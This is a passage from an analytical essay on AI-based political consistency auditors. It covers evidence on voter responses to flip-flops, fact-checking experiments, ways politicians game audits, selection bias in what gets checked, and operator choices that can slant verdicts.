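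An auditor that flagged every reversal in the same neutral words would therefore hurt some politicians far more than others. A politician who dropped an unpopular position after seeing a poll might lose no support. One who dropped a popular position after seeing evidence that it was wrong would lose support both for the inconsistency and for the new position.

That second politician may have some room to persuade voters. EGAP's *The Effect of Politicians' Positions on Constituent Opinion in the U.S* summarizes field experiments with sitting legislators. Voters became more likely to support a position they had opposed after getting a letter in which their legislator simply stated it, and a long justification made no detectable difference. There was little sign that voters punished legislators for disagreeing with them. However, the experiments concerned disagreement rather than inconsistency,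 and voters may be less willing to follow a legislator whose old position is on the screen next to the new one.

### What a reason is worth

The clearest evidence on how voters respond to reasons for a reversal comes from studies of presidents and war. In *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), Levy, McKoy and colleagues told 2,226 Americans about a country that had invaded its neighbor. Depending on the version, the US president either threatened to send troops if the attack continued or said the United States would stay out, and then either kept to that position or reversed it. Some people read that the reversal followed new information about American interests. The table shows how many approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

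| What the president did | No new information mentioned | New information mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| Threatened force, then used it | 53% | not tested |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 51% |

The president lost 22 points by backing down from the threat, compared with staying out from the start. When new information was the reason for backing down, the president gained 14 points instead, a 36-point difference. The president lost 12 points by going to war after promising to stay out, but almost none when new information was the reason.

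An auditor that compared only the two statements would correctly flag all four reversals in the same way, because the president was inconsistent each time. But viewers who saw the flag without the reason would miss the fact that mattered most to these participants. This is another reason to print the politician's own explanation next to the flag, or to state that the politician has not given one.

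The "new information" in this experiment was unusually convincing because people also read that military experts agreed with the president. In a follow-up survey, Levy and colleagues tested the new information and the experts' agreement separately, and each helped the president on its own. An earlier experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), which used the same wording, found a smaller benefit. In it, 39 percent approved of a president who made a threat and backed down after new information, compared with 33 percent for one who never got involved. That difference could be due to chance.

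When a politician changes position without explanation, people sometimes supply a reason themselves. Levy and colleagues asked participants who had read about an unexplained reversal whether they thought new information lay behind it. Those who read about a president going to war after promising not to were 8 points more likely to think so than those who read about a president backing down. That may be one reason why the first kind of reversal hurt the president less. Abraham Lincoln made that kind of reversal in 1861, when he wrote in April that he had no purpose to invade Virginia and was planning an attack there by the end of June. An auditor would have been right to flag the change, and most readers would have known that a war had begun.

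Robison's experiments suggest that explaining a change of position also helps on ordinary domestic issues, although some reasons work better than others. On the Dream Act, a candidate who said the old position had come to seem unfair roughly halved the penalty, while one who weighed the bill's advantages against its costs to government got almost no benefit. On the patent bill, an appeal to conscience cut the penalty from 0.40 to 0.15 standard deviations, and an appeal to new information cut it to 0.04.

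It isn't clear why the reasons worked. The patent vignette never mentioned which side the member had taken, so the reasons couldn't have worked there by persuading people to share the politician's new view. They also didn't make the politician's motives look better. People who heard the appeal to new information still thought that political motives, such as winning re-election, mattered more than the member's own policy views. Perhaps voters want a politician to acknowledge the change and explain it.

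Participants heard only the politician's side, as Robison acknowledges. In a real campaign, Pruitt's opponent would call the new ambulance figures an excuse. A politician can also explain badly. John Kerry's remark in the 2004 presidential race, "I actually did vote for the $87 billion before I voted against it," did him more harm than silence probably would have.

Nasr and Hoes (2023), in *The times they are a‐changin'*, found contrary evidence in Germany. They tested whether voters would tolerate a party's sudden reversal if a major crisis or scientific evidence lay behind it, and voters still tended to penalize the party. Voters may hold parties to their programs more strictly than they hold individual politicians to their statements, but the result is a reason not to assume that voters will always excuse a well-justified reversal.

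The source of the criticism may matter too. In *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire*, Gooch (2022) found that a recent change of position lowered both how much people liked a candidate and how competent they thought the candidate was. But Gooch explains in *While the public punishes politicians who flip-flop, criticism from the media may backfire* that the penalty was smaller when the media or another unelected group also criticized the candidate for the change. An auditor belongs to an unelected group almost by definition. If the effect carries over to auditors, an operator who scolds Pruitt for her reversal would help her more than one who only prints the two statements with their dates.

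### The case that tracking rewards honesty

Even if flags changed few votes, they could improve politics by changing what politicians say. Forethought makes this argument for its reliability tracker. A politician who makes an impossible promise gets attention at once but may never face consequences, because most voters have forgotten the promise by the time it fails. If anyone could see politicians' records when they made a new promise, past failures would count against it, and politicians would have a reason to promise only what they could deliver. Forethought hopes for a stable state in which politicians benefit from honesty because everyone expects everyone else to check.

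The argument depends on voters using the tracker and caring about the results, and Forethought lists getting people to care among the main challenges. It also depends on politicians becoming more honest instead of better at evasion. Campaign professionals have given conflicting accounts of how much fact-checking constrains them. In 2012, a presidential candidate's pollster said, "We're not going to let our campaign be dictated by fact checkers." Two years later, the Republican consultant Rick Wilson complained that there was "less and less latitude for B.S. in ads". Two field experiments offer better evidence than either remark.

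### Warning letters to American legislators

*The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2014) reports an experiment on 1,169 state legislators in nine states that each had a local branch of PolitiFact. In about the ten weeks before the November 2012 election, Nyhan and Reifler sent a random third of the legislators three letters. Each letter warned that a bad rating could damage the legislator's reputation and chances of re-election, and included two examples of PolitiFact's worst rating, "Pants on Fire". Another third received letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest received nothing.

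The researchers then counted legislators who got a PolitiFact rating of "Half True" or worse, or whose accuracy someone questioned in the news media. This happened to 1.3 percent of those who got the warnings and 2.8 percent of the others. The neutral letters made no significant difference, so the threat apparently mattered, not the feeling of being watched by researchers.

The fall of more than half is based on only 27 legislators, 5 who received the warnings and 22 who did not. If the letters had no effect, we would expect about 9 of the 27 to be in the warned group. The result for the combined measure had a p-value of 0.028 on a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement. The usual two-sided test would double that to about 0.056, narrowly missing the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The experiment gives some support to the idea that a threat of exposure deters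 false statements, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

The measure also counts criticism, which is an imperfect guide to accuracy. A legislator can avoid criticism by telling the truth, by keeping quiet or by saying nothing specific enough to check. Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that warned legislators kept quiet. The warned legislators received about as many PolitiFact ratings of any kind as the others, appeared in about as many news articles and had about as many pages on their websites. But Nyhan and Reifler note that the warned legislators may have made fewer specific factual claims, a possibility the study did not test.

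Nyhan and Reifler also mention that politicians might worry less about fact checks if they were common, which would matter for an auditor covering everyone. Very few state legislators were fact-checked in 2012, so a single bad fact check could stand out. Nyhan and Reifler expect that more checking would make politicians more careful overall, but their study of letters sent to legislators can't show what happens when half of a candidate's claims are rated "disputed" every week.

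### Fact checks of Italian members of parliament

In the newer Italian experiment, *Fact-Checking Politicians*, Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026) used real fact checks and worked with Pagella Politica, Italy's main political fact-checking organization. They followed 55 middle-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021 and collected all their public statements from the four main news agencies.

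During the ten middle weeks, the team drew one politician at random each week from those who had made an incorrect statement the week before, then drew one of that politician's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published a fact check of it the following Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. No politician was drawn twice, so ten received a fact check and 45 didn't. All 55 also got general information about fact-checking, so the team could separate the effect of being fact-checked from that of a general reminder about fact-checking.

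Random selection matters here because fact-checkers normally choose claims that are in the news. A politician who has just made a notorious false claim might be more careful for a while even without a fact check, and researchers making an ordinary comparison would credit the fact-checkers.

Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a fact check. The drop was more than a quarter of a standard deviation and lasted up to eight weeks, whereas much of the effect of corrections on voters fades within two weeks. The sample was small, but the researchers found the same pattern in a pilot study and in a separate study of ordinary fact checks.

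However, the politicians did not make more correct statements. They dropped some incorrect statements and replaced others with ones that nobody could verify, such as general political rhetoric. Nyhan and Reifler had left this possibility open.

A reliability tracker could misrepresent how a politician responds to fact-checking. Suppose a politician usually makes 10 correct, 5 incorrect and 10 unverifiable statements a month, and after a fact check makes 10, 3 and 11. The share of checkable statements that are correct rises from 67 to 77 percent, so the politician would look more honest on the tracker. The public benefits from hearing two fewer false claims, but it hears no additional correct ones and one more that can't be verified.

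Mattozzi and colleagues think the best explanation is that each further fact check hurts a politician more than the last. This could be because voters forgive one false claim but not a habit, or because the politician hopes for a higher post that requires a reputation for competence. If they are right, a permanent auditor would keep up the pressure better than a one-off check. The experiment can't show what would happen without any fact-checkers, because every Italian politician already faced some risk of being checked.

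Both experiments concern false statements, which politicians can avoid being flagged for by saying something true instead. But the surest way to avoid being flagged for inconsistency is never to change position, even when the old one turns out to be wrong.

### Keeping a policy that has failed

Andrea Prat's theoretical paper *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) distinguishes between seeing what an official does and seeing the results. Seeing the results helps the public, but seeing only the actions can do harm, because an official who wants to look capable may do what people expect of a capable official and ignore private information that points the other way. A consistency audit mostly reveals statements and votes rather than their results, so this risk largely applies to it.

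In *Leadership and Pandering* (2001), Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts model a leader who may choose a popular policy despite knowing it is a mistake. The temptation is strongest when the election is close and voters are unlikely to learn in time how the policy worked. *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, a study of American presidents, argues more generally that public checks can push leaders toward policies that leave voters worse off if voters never find out that a policy was poor, or won't punish it.

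Suppose Pruitt wins and, as she promised, pays small hospitals to keep their surgical wards open at night. A year later, an internal review shows that patients do worse there than in larger hospitals farther away. She can end the program or keep it.

If she ends it, voters who notice the reversal will cost her 10 points of support. Without an auditor, there is a 30 percent chance that they notice, so the expected cost is 3 points. If she keeps it, there is a 20 percent chance that the bad results come out before the next election and cost her 30 points, an expected 6 points. A governor who cares only about support ends the program when:

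chance that voters notice the reversal × its cost < chance that they learn of the failure × its cost

| Situation | Cost of ending the program | Cost of keeping it | Pruitt's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 3 | 6 | End it |
| Auditor flags every reversal | 10 | 6 | Keep it |
| Auditor also reports results, so that voters have a 50% chance of learning of the failure | 10 | 15 | End it |
| Auditor flags the reversal with her reason, which cuts its cost to 4 points | 4 | 6 | End it |

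In the second row, the auditor accurately reports a real reversal, but patients continue to have surgery in the wrong place because Pruitt expects that report. The remedies in the last two rows are to audit outcomes as well as words and to show the reason for a change.

The same flag can also deter a corrupt reversal. Suppose instead that the program works, but a hospital chain offers Pruitt advertising worth 5 points of support if she ends it. Without an auditor, she expects to lose only 3 points for reversing her position, so she takes the offer. An auditor raises that loss to 10 points, so she refuses. An auditor that flags every reversal deters both corrupt and sensible ones. Which effect is larger depends on how often politicians change position for each kind of reason, which a list of flags does not show.

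The numbers are invented, and real politicians also care about patients. But Robison notes that charges of flip-flopping already discourage legislators from compromising, because a compromise nearly always means voting for something they once opposed. An auditor that exposed every such vote could make it harder to pass a budget.

### Ways to game an audit

Politicians who expect an audit can change how they speak in several ways without becoming more honest or consistent. The proposed defenses against this all have weaknesses.

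The Italian politicians moved toward unverifiable statements, and voters may not punish this. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* argues, with support from a laboratory experiment, that ambiguous campaigning can work in a polarized society. Forethought's scoring of vague claims gave "I stood up for rural hospitals" 0.7 and would give Pruitt's specific but false "not one has closed" zero. Both scores are fair, but they give Pruitt an incentive to use the vague claim next time.

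A better defense might be to publish the share of a politician's statements that were specific enough to check, next to the share that were right. In the invented example of the Italian politician, the checkable share falls from 60 to 54 percent after the fact check, so readers would see the increase in vagueness along with the better accuracy score. The measure would need careful interpretation, because an honest speech about what a society owes its sick people may contain few checkable claims.

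Politicians can respond to exposure by saying less in public, which leaves fewer statements to compare. The best-known evidence comes from Vietnam, where Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran (2012) arranged for a newspaper's website to publish information about what randomly chosen delegates did in the National Assembly. On average, this made no difference to how the delegates performed. But where internet use was high, and the exposure therefore greater, delegates took less part in debates and were less likely to be re-elected.

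Vietnam has a single ruling party, and delegates there had reason to fear embarrassing its leaders more than disappointing voters. In a competitive election, silence also hurts a candidate for governor, who needs attention. Politicians with safe seats lose the least by staying silent. An auditor could record which debates and interviews a candidate declined, although the candidate may have had good reasons. Forethought suggests leaderboards that score people on both their trustworthiness and how novel or interesting their claims are. That would discourage dullness, but someone would have to judge what is interesting, and in politics provocative claims would probably score well.

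Politicians can delete old posts and pages before anyone compares them with new ones. This is the easiest tactic to defeat, because an auditor can save a dated copy of everything, though it can't recover what was deleted before it started. Forethought suggests tracking deletions, but this could punish a politician who took down a false claim and said so. The auditor could treat deletions that come with a public correction differently.

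If Pruitt's own words go on her record, she can leave the riskiest statements to a spokesperson, a friendly commentator or a group that buys advertisements. She can also say that "people are saying" something without asserting it herself. None of Forethought's measures for reliability tracking deals with this directly. Its separate idea, provenance tracing, would follow a claim back through everyone who repeated it and could show that the claim began with her campaign.

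An AI auditor often couldn't tell whether a politician knew about an ally's words or actions. Hakeem Jeffries' office denied that he knew about his staffer's post-scanning program, and an auditor has no way to test such a denial. If it put every ally's words on a politician's record, it would misattribute them, as software does when it confuses two speakers. It could instead keep a separate record for the campaign and name the speaker of each statement. Viewers could then see when a candidate and her spokesperson contradicted each other, without the auditor recording that she had contradicted herself.

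Since giving a reason can undo the damage from a reversal, politicians will learn to have one ready. Robison's fictional member of Congress said only that "more details emerged about the bill", without specifying them. That was enough to restore ratings to where they would have been without any change in position. Hillary Clinton also cited new information to explain some of her reversals.

An auditor is better placed than most voters to deal with this, because it can check what the new information was and when it became public. If Pruitt says that ambulance figures changed her mind, the auditor can look up when they were published. If they came out a month after she changed her position, they can't have been the reason, unless she saw them early. If they came out before, her account is at least possible, and the auditor can report that without claiming to know what she was thinking.

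**Attacking the auditor.** Forethought expects people with poor ratings to call the ratings unreliable and perhaps to build rival tools that rate them better. The experiment in which a warning of bias made ChatGPT's arguments less persuasive suggests that calling the ratings unreliable would partly work. A favorable rating from a rival tool could work better, because the politician wouldn't have to persuade anyone that the first tool was wrong. When two tools disagree, most supporters will believe the one they like.

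## How the choice of what to audit shapes the political agenda

Even if every verdict an auditor publishes about Joan Pruitt and her opponent is correct, its operator can make one candidate look worse by choosing whose statements to check, on which subjects and in which week of the campaign. Human fact-checkers also have to choose what to check, and studies suggest that they agree fairly well on what is true but often pick different claims. Letting the public choose produces a very different set of claims and introduces other biases.

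### From Chapel Hill to an auditor

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw studied agenda-setting during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers closely matched the issues that the news media emphasized, according to Montgomery College's textbook chapter *Agenda Setting Theory*. The study, published in 1972, started a large field of research, although a correlation in one town can't show whether voters followed the news or editors followed the voters.

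That research later expanded from issues to candidates' images and the attributes that news coverage emphasizes (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004). An auditor could influence both which issues get attention and which attributes voters use to judge candidates. If eight of its ten flags on Pruitt concern hospitals, the coverage that follows will probably be about hospitals and not schools. A running count of contradictions also encourages voters to judge candidates by their consistency, which helps a politician who has defended the same bad policy for 20 years.

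The textbook chapter attributes agenda-setting to the combined effect of a very large number of messages on one issue, so a single flag probably matters little. But software can issue hundreds of flags in a campaign, and its operator can choose which issues they cover. An auditor with a small audience would presumably have little influence unless newsrooms repeated its output.

### Ten flags against two

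Suppose that Pruitt and her opponent each contradict themselves in 2 percent of their statements. Pruitt leads in the polls, so the operator audits 500 of her statements and only 100 of her opponent's. A perfect auditor would find:

Pruitt: 500 × 0.02 = 10 flags

Opponent: 100 × 0.02 = 2 flags

A headline saying that the auditor flagged ten inconsistencies by Pruitt and two by her opponent would be true, but most readers would wrongly conclude that Pruitt was less consistent.

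Counts of human fact checks can mislead in the same way. *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (Stencel, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the work of 50 state and local fact-checking projects before the 2022 midterms. These projects checked Iowa's governor, Kim Reynolds, on 28 claims, more than any other politician, mostly because a Cedar Rapids newspaper went through two of her speeches thoroughly. Its two articles on those speeches accounted for 20 of the 28 claims.

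Publishing rates fixes the invented example, since 10/500 and 2/100 are both 2 percent. But rates are only fair if the audited statements are representative. Suppose Pruitt and her opponent each make 1,000 statements during the campaign, of which 20 are inconsistent. The operator audits 100 statements from each. It picks the opponent's at random and finds 2 inconsistencies, the expected number. It picks Pruitt's 100 most suspicious-looking statements, which include 15 of her 20 inconsistencies. The published rates are 15 percent for Pruitt and 2 percent for her opponent, even though the two are equally consistent.

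The general formula is:

published rate = (p × r) / (p × r + 1 − p)

In this formula, p is the true rate, and r is how many times more likely the operator is to audit an inconsistent statement than a consistent one. For Pruitt, p is 0.02 and r is about 8.6, which gives a published rate of 15 percent. When r is 1, as in a random sample, the published rate equals the true rate.

An operator could bias the choice of what to audit without meaning to. A politician with a reputation for flip-flopping attracts more tips and closer attention. These produce more flags, which then seem to confirm the reputation.

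Politicians misuse small samples too. In a 2011 debate, Michele Bachmann said that PolitiFact had found "everything that I said was true" in an earlier debate. The American Press Institute reports that PolitiFact had rated only two of her statements, one "Mostly True" and the other "Pants on Fire".

### Whom fact-checkers leave out

Few politicians are fact-checked. Stencel and colleagues found that state and local outlets checked at least one claim by 19 of the 50 governors in 2022, but by only 33 of the 435 US representatives and 47 of the 7,386 state legislators. Half the states had no local outlet that checked political claims consistently. As a state senator, Pruitt could probably have said almost anything about hospitals without a fact-checker noticing. An auditor could do the most good by covering politicians like him, whose claims usually go unchecked.

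Of the 942 claims from identifiably political sources, 59 percent came from Republicans or conservatives and 41 percent from Democrats or progressives. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) describes "coverage bias" as reporting negative news mainly about one side, for instance by frequently labeling its statements false. The 59–41 split doesn't prove such a bias. Hegemann, in a paper from the London School of Economics, cites research on social media in which fact-checkers flagged conservative accounts more often because those accounts shared more misinformation. Hegemann also cites a 2019 survey in which 70 percent of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favor one side.

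Settling the question would take an estimate of how many doubtful claims each side made in total, which fact-checkers' archives can't provide. *FACTors* (2025), a study of fact-checking organizations, used a language model to detect political leanings in text. The model rated more organizations as leaning left than right, but the paper says the scores are not decisive. The scores also reflect how the articles are worded, not which claims the organizations picked.

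### The argument over selection

Academics have argued about this for more than a decade. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) accused fact-checkers of treating political facts as if they were never open to interpretation. They objected, for example, that fact-checkers rate predictions before anyone can know the outcome and give a single rating to a statement that contains several facts.

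In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler's critique, which included how fact-checkers select statements, itself suffered from selection effects. They had taken examples from organizations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives similar results for ads from the 2008 and 2012 races. Two or three major fact-checkers had examined the same 150 claims, and they agreed on 95 to 100 percent of them, depending on the year and the fact-checkers involved.

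Uscinski (2015) argued in a rejoinder, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, that fact-checkers could agree because they share political biases as easily as because they all see the truth. Agreement alone can't rule this out. More fundamentally, these agreement figures can't show whether the outlets chose claims fairly, because a study of claims that several outlets checked leaves out every claim that only one outlet picked.

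The complaint about statements with several facts also applies to live audits. In a 2016 debate, Donald Trump said that Bill Clinton had been impeached, had lost his law license and had paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones. *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions* (Tucker, 2016) describes how Politico called Trump wrong because the payment was a settlement, while the New York Times used the same evidence to rate the statement "mostly accurate". Software that splits the sentence into three claims does not have to choose which part matters most. But it turns one sentence into three verdicts, two of them favorable, so an operator who publishes totals has to decide whether to count sentences or claims.

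### How little fact-checkers overlap

Arya and colleagues take the small overlap between Snopes and PolitiFact from *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023). Lee and colleagues used software to compare 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 PolitiFact articles and found a match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The ratings differed in 228 of these, mostly because the two sites used different scales, emphasized different parts of a claim or had checked slightly different claims. Lee and colleagues found only one real contradiction.

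The overlap is approximate. In a test reported in the study's appendix, Lee and colleagues' software found 69 percent of the real matches, and a quarter of the matches it reported were wrong. Those errors roughly cancel out, so the true overlap is probably still well under 10 percent. The overlap is low partly because Snopes checks many internet rumors, while PolitiFact concentrates on politics. The low figure shows how much freedom fact-checkers have in choosing claims, but not that they use it to help a party.

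Outlets that cover the same subject overlap more, but still not much. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. PolitiFact had published 1,178 checks and the Post 325, with 77 claims in common. Lim concluded that both had checked only about one statement in ten. The two outlets agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on claims in the middle, such as those rated "Half True". A 2017 draft of the study, quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), put overall agreement (kappa) at 0.52.

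Live coverage shows much the same pattern. Tucker counted 81 claims that seven news organizations checked during or just after a 2016 presidential debate. Only 24 were checked by more than one organization, and the organizations disagreed on three of those. Just one organization checked each of the other 57 claims, or 70 percent, so people following different organizations would have seen quite different lists of what the candidates got wrong.

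Fact-checkers' selections overlap more when an outlet tries to cover one person thoroughly. The Washington Post kept a running database of Trump's false and misleading claims as president, and Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Checking Journalistic Fact-Checkers*, found that it had covered 77.4 percent of the Trump statements that PolitiFact had checked. This thoroughness made the choice among his statements less important, but the Post had still chosen to give Trump that much coverage.

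Voters now have fewer fact-checkers whose choices of what to check they can compare. The Washington Post abandoned its Fact Checker after its longtime author, Glenn Kessler, left in July 2025. More than 30 fact-checking projects closed that year while 10 opened, according to the Duke Reporters' Lab. If a single auditor replaced several newsrooms, its choices of what to audit would face less competition, however accurate its verdicts were.

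### What people ask about

Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that look false, so they seldom publish a "true" verdict. Users of X who ask Grok about a post choose differently. Wack and Warren took a 10 percent sample of verification requests from January and February 2026 and compared Grok's verdicts with those of other systems:

| Source of the verdicts | Share that were "true" |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin Watch, answering readers' questions | 73.7% |
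| Grok, on posts that X users asked about | 51.4% |
| Snopes | 29% |
| Community Notes that users wrote on the same posts | 27.3% |
| PolitiFact | 11% |
| 39 fact-checking organizations combined | 8% |

The definitions vary slightly. For example, the Snopes and PolitiFact figures include "Mostly True", and the Community Notes figure counts notes that call a post "not misleading". But these differences are far too small to explain the gap between Grok and the professionals. When people doubt a post on X, it seems to be true about half the time, while most fact-checkers concentrate on claims that turn out to be false.

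The 51.4 percent figure depends on Grok's answers being right. A Perplexity model that checked a sample gave nearly the same share, 50.2 percent, but both bots could be calling posts true too often. Some requests are jokes or taunts, and when Wack and Warren excluded those that seemed insincere, the share rose to 53.2 percent. These figures don't cover people who don't use X, or doubts that users never raise with Grok.

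Journalists can publish many fact-checks that confirm claims if they start from readers' questions, as the nonprofit newsroom Wisconsin Watch does. Its fact-checks are short yes-or-no answers, and Stencel and colleagues report that these answers made up eight of its ten most popular stories in November 2022. Newsrooms may be wrong to assume that fact-checks attract readers only when they expose falsehoods.

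On X's Community Notes, a display rule hides some of the work contributors have already done. A note appears under a post only if it calls the post misleading and enough raters find it helpful. In Wack and Warren's sample, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, none of which X could display under this rule. Of the ratings these notes received, 60.6 percent were "Helpful", compared with 50.0 percent for critical notes.

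Critical notes reach few posts as well. Of the 29,294 posts in the sample, 15.6 percent had a note of any kind and 3.3 percent had one on display. Among posts about politics, 20.2 percent had a note, compared with 11.1 percent of posts about the economy, although Grok judged fairly similar shares of the two to be true. In October 2026, AFP reported a finding by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, that 93.1 percent of false claims about the midterms had no Community Note. EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026) points out that AFP didn't explain the calculation. AI also writes a growing share of the notes rated helpful, about 18 percent in early January 2026, up from 11 percent in December, according to Indicator.

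### Who does the asking

An auditor that answers requests would follow its users' interests. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges with Grok from its first three months on X, in spring 2025. Only 17.8 percent were requests for verification. Politics came up in 38.0 percent of all exchanges, slightly more than entertainment at 35.5 percent. Four in five prompts were replies in existing threads, and people asked for verification a median of six hours after the post appeared. Users were mostly reacting to what X had shown them, so the platform's ranking of posts had influenced the agenda before they asked anything.

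No small group dominated the questions put to Grok. About 77 percent of users asked it only once, and the most active 1 percent accounted for under 9 percent of prompts. The median reply had only 44 views, so one person's question has almost no power to set the political agenda.

User requests can still produce an uneven audit. Renault and colleagues found that both Democrats and Republicans were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans, and that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often. An auditor that answered every request on X would therefore publish more verdicts on Republicans, even if its operator chose none of the posts. As with the 59–41 split among local fact checks, this imbalance alone wouldn't prove bias.

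*Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) introduced Indicator's public tracker, which ranks the posts that attract the most English-language requests to Grok. For each post, it shows the number of requests, Grok's typical answer and any Community Notes. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on breaking news, but argues that a large number of requests is a good sign that a post contains viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim, whatever Grok answers.

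That makes the tracker a sensible source of leads for journalists, but an audit of politicians based on it would be open to manipulation. A campaign could ask its supporters to tag Grok under every post by the opponent, and the count would look like public doubt. Mantzarlis mentions one case of similar manipulation, visible in the tracker's data, in which a prominent user subverted the Community Notes rating process.

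### Four ways to choose

Arya and colleagues write that professional fact-checkers choose claims case by case, without formal guidelines. The operator of an AI auditor could instead adopt a fixed rule. The main options are to audit everything, draw a random sample, give each politician an equal quota, or answer users' requests.

Auditing everything prevents the operator from choosing which of a politician's statements to ignore. But an audit can cover only what is on record. A senator leaves votes and hearing transcripts, while a business owner running for the first time may leave a few interviews. Some issues also have better data than others. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of three fact-checkers on climate change, racism and the national debt, in which only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. An auditor that relies on official statistics will produce more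 findings on hospital closures than on discrimination, even if voters care equally about both.

Differences in how many old statements are on file particularly distort a consistency audit. Suppose any new sentence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of conflicting with any given old statement. If Pruitt has 5,000 old statements on file, about 4.9 percent of her new sentences will conflict with at least one. For a newcomer with 200, the figure is about 0.2 percent. Pruitt would look about 24 times as inconsistent as the newcomer, even if they had the same habits. The operator could check each candidate's new sentences against only their statements from the past year, but the audit would miss reversals of older positions.

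Random sampling is the best way to estimate how often a politician is inconsistent, because the operator doesn't choose which statements are checked. It needs large samples, though, because inconsistencies are rare. Suppose the operator samples 200 statements from each of two politicians who are both inconsistent 2 percent of the time. It expects 4 flags for each, but there is a better than 40 percent chance that one will have at least twice as many flags as the other. With 2,000 statements each, that chance falls to well under 1 percent. Software can check samples of that size, which human fact-checkers could hardly manage.

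A random sample also misses most of the individual cases that voters would want to hear about. If the auditor checks one statement in ten, it has a 90 percent chance of skipping Pruitt's false claim that no rural hospital has closed. The operator can reduce this problem by checking all the suspicious statements and a random share of the rest, then weighting the results. In the earlier example, Pruitt's 100 suspicious statements contained 15 inconsistencies and her other 900 contained 5. If the auditor checks one in five of the 900, it should find about one inconsistency, which stands for five:

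(15 + 5 × 1) / 1,000 = 2 percent

This estimates the true rate while still catching most inconsistencies. It works only if the operator records how it chose each statement, and the estimate will vary from sample to sample.

**Equal quotas** would have prevented the ten-to-two headline, since auditing 300 random statements from each candidate should produce about 6 flags apiece. The sampling has to be random because a quota alone still lets the operator choose which 300 statements to audit. Quotas also hide differences in volume. A candidate who speaks ten times as often as her opponent, with the same rate of false claims, misleads the public more.

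A quota on published flags would be much worse than a quota on checks. If Pruitt had 40 inconsistencies and her opponent had 4, a broadcaster that showed four from each for balance would hide a real difference. With either quota, the operator would also have to decide which politicians the quota covers, and a rule limited to the two main parties would exempt everyone else.

Auditing the statements that users ask about brings in doubts that experts overlook, including doubts about true statements. It also directs attention to famous politicians and gives more influence to whoever can organize the most requests. Few people would ask about an obscure state legislator, so this rule would add little scrutiny of the thousands of politicians whom nobody checks now.

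As a reasonable compromise, the operator could publish rates based only on random samples, with their margins of error, and separately use requests and suspicious statements to find individual cases worth reporting. It should never add cases found this way to the rates.

### After everything has a verdict

When a system checks every claim, no one has to choose what to check, but the operator still has to rank the results and decide which to display. LiveFC listed 691 claims in the 2024 Biden–Trump debate. If a broadcaster had room for 20, viewers would see about 3 percent of them. The system labeled 205 of Trump's claims and 170 of Biden's "disputed", so a producer could have filled all 20 places with disputed claims from either man without changing any verdict. Picking 20 disputed claims at random would have given about 11 of Trump's and 9 of Biden's.

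Software could do the ranking, but someone has to choose the criteria. A check-worthiness score learned from past editors' choices would tend to reproduce those editors' priorities. Ranking by audience size would favor flags on front-runners, and ranking by seriousness would require someone to judge whether a reversal on hospitals matters more than one on taxes.

Operators also choose when to display flags. Lee and colleagues found that American fact-checkers published most around the 2020 election, which makes sense because voters need the information then. But the effects of corrections fade within weeks, and the same may be true of flags. If an operator released its audit of the opponent's archive in June and its audit of Pruitt's in late October, it would have covered both in full, but Pruitt's flags would be fresher in voters' minds on election day.

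Selective display of verdicts is easier to detect than selective checking of claims. When a newsroom never checks a claim, nobody knows what the verdict would have been. If an operator publishes every verdict with its date, including "supported" ones and those it left off the screen, a rival newspaper can count what the broadcast omitted and report any slant. Most viewers will never open the full list, so they would depend on others to do this.

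## Who controls the auditor and what can hold it to account

An operator that publishes every verdict lets its rivals check what it chose to show. But the operator also controls the settings that produce the verdicts, and it can bias those settings without publishing a false statement. Researchers have tested several safeguards against this, but each fails in some situation that matters for live politics.

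### Five settings that can tilt a verdict

Suppose an auditor is about to judge Joan Pruitt's record on rural hospitals. Its operator has already made at least five choices:

| Setting | A choice that helps Pruitt | A choice that hurts her |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted sources | Only the hospital trade association's list of closures | Any local news report of a closure |
| Instructions to the model | "Read ambiguous statements charitably" | "Point out statements that could mislead" |
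| Threshold | Flag a conflict when the model is 95 percent sure | Flag it at 60 percent |
| Wording | "Updated her position in 2024" | "Reversed herself in 2024" |
| Ranking | Hospital claims last | Hospital claims first |

An editor could defend any of these choices, but applying the middle column to Pruitt and the last one to her opponent would slant the results. So would trying several settings and keeping the ones that hurt her most.

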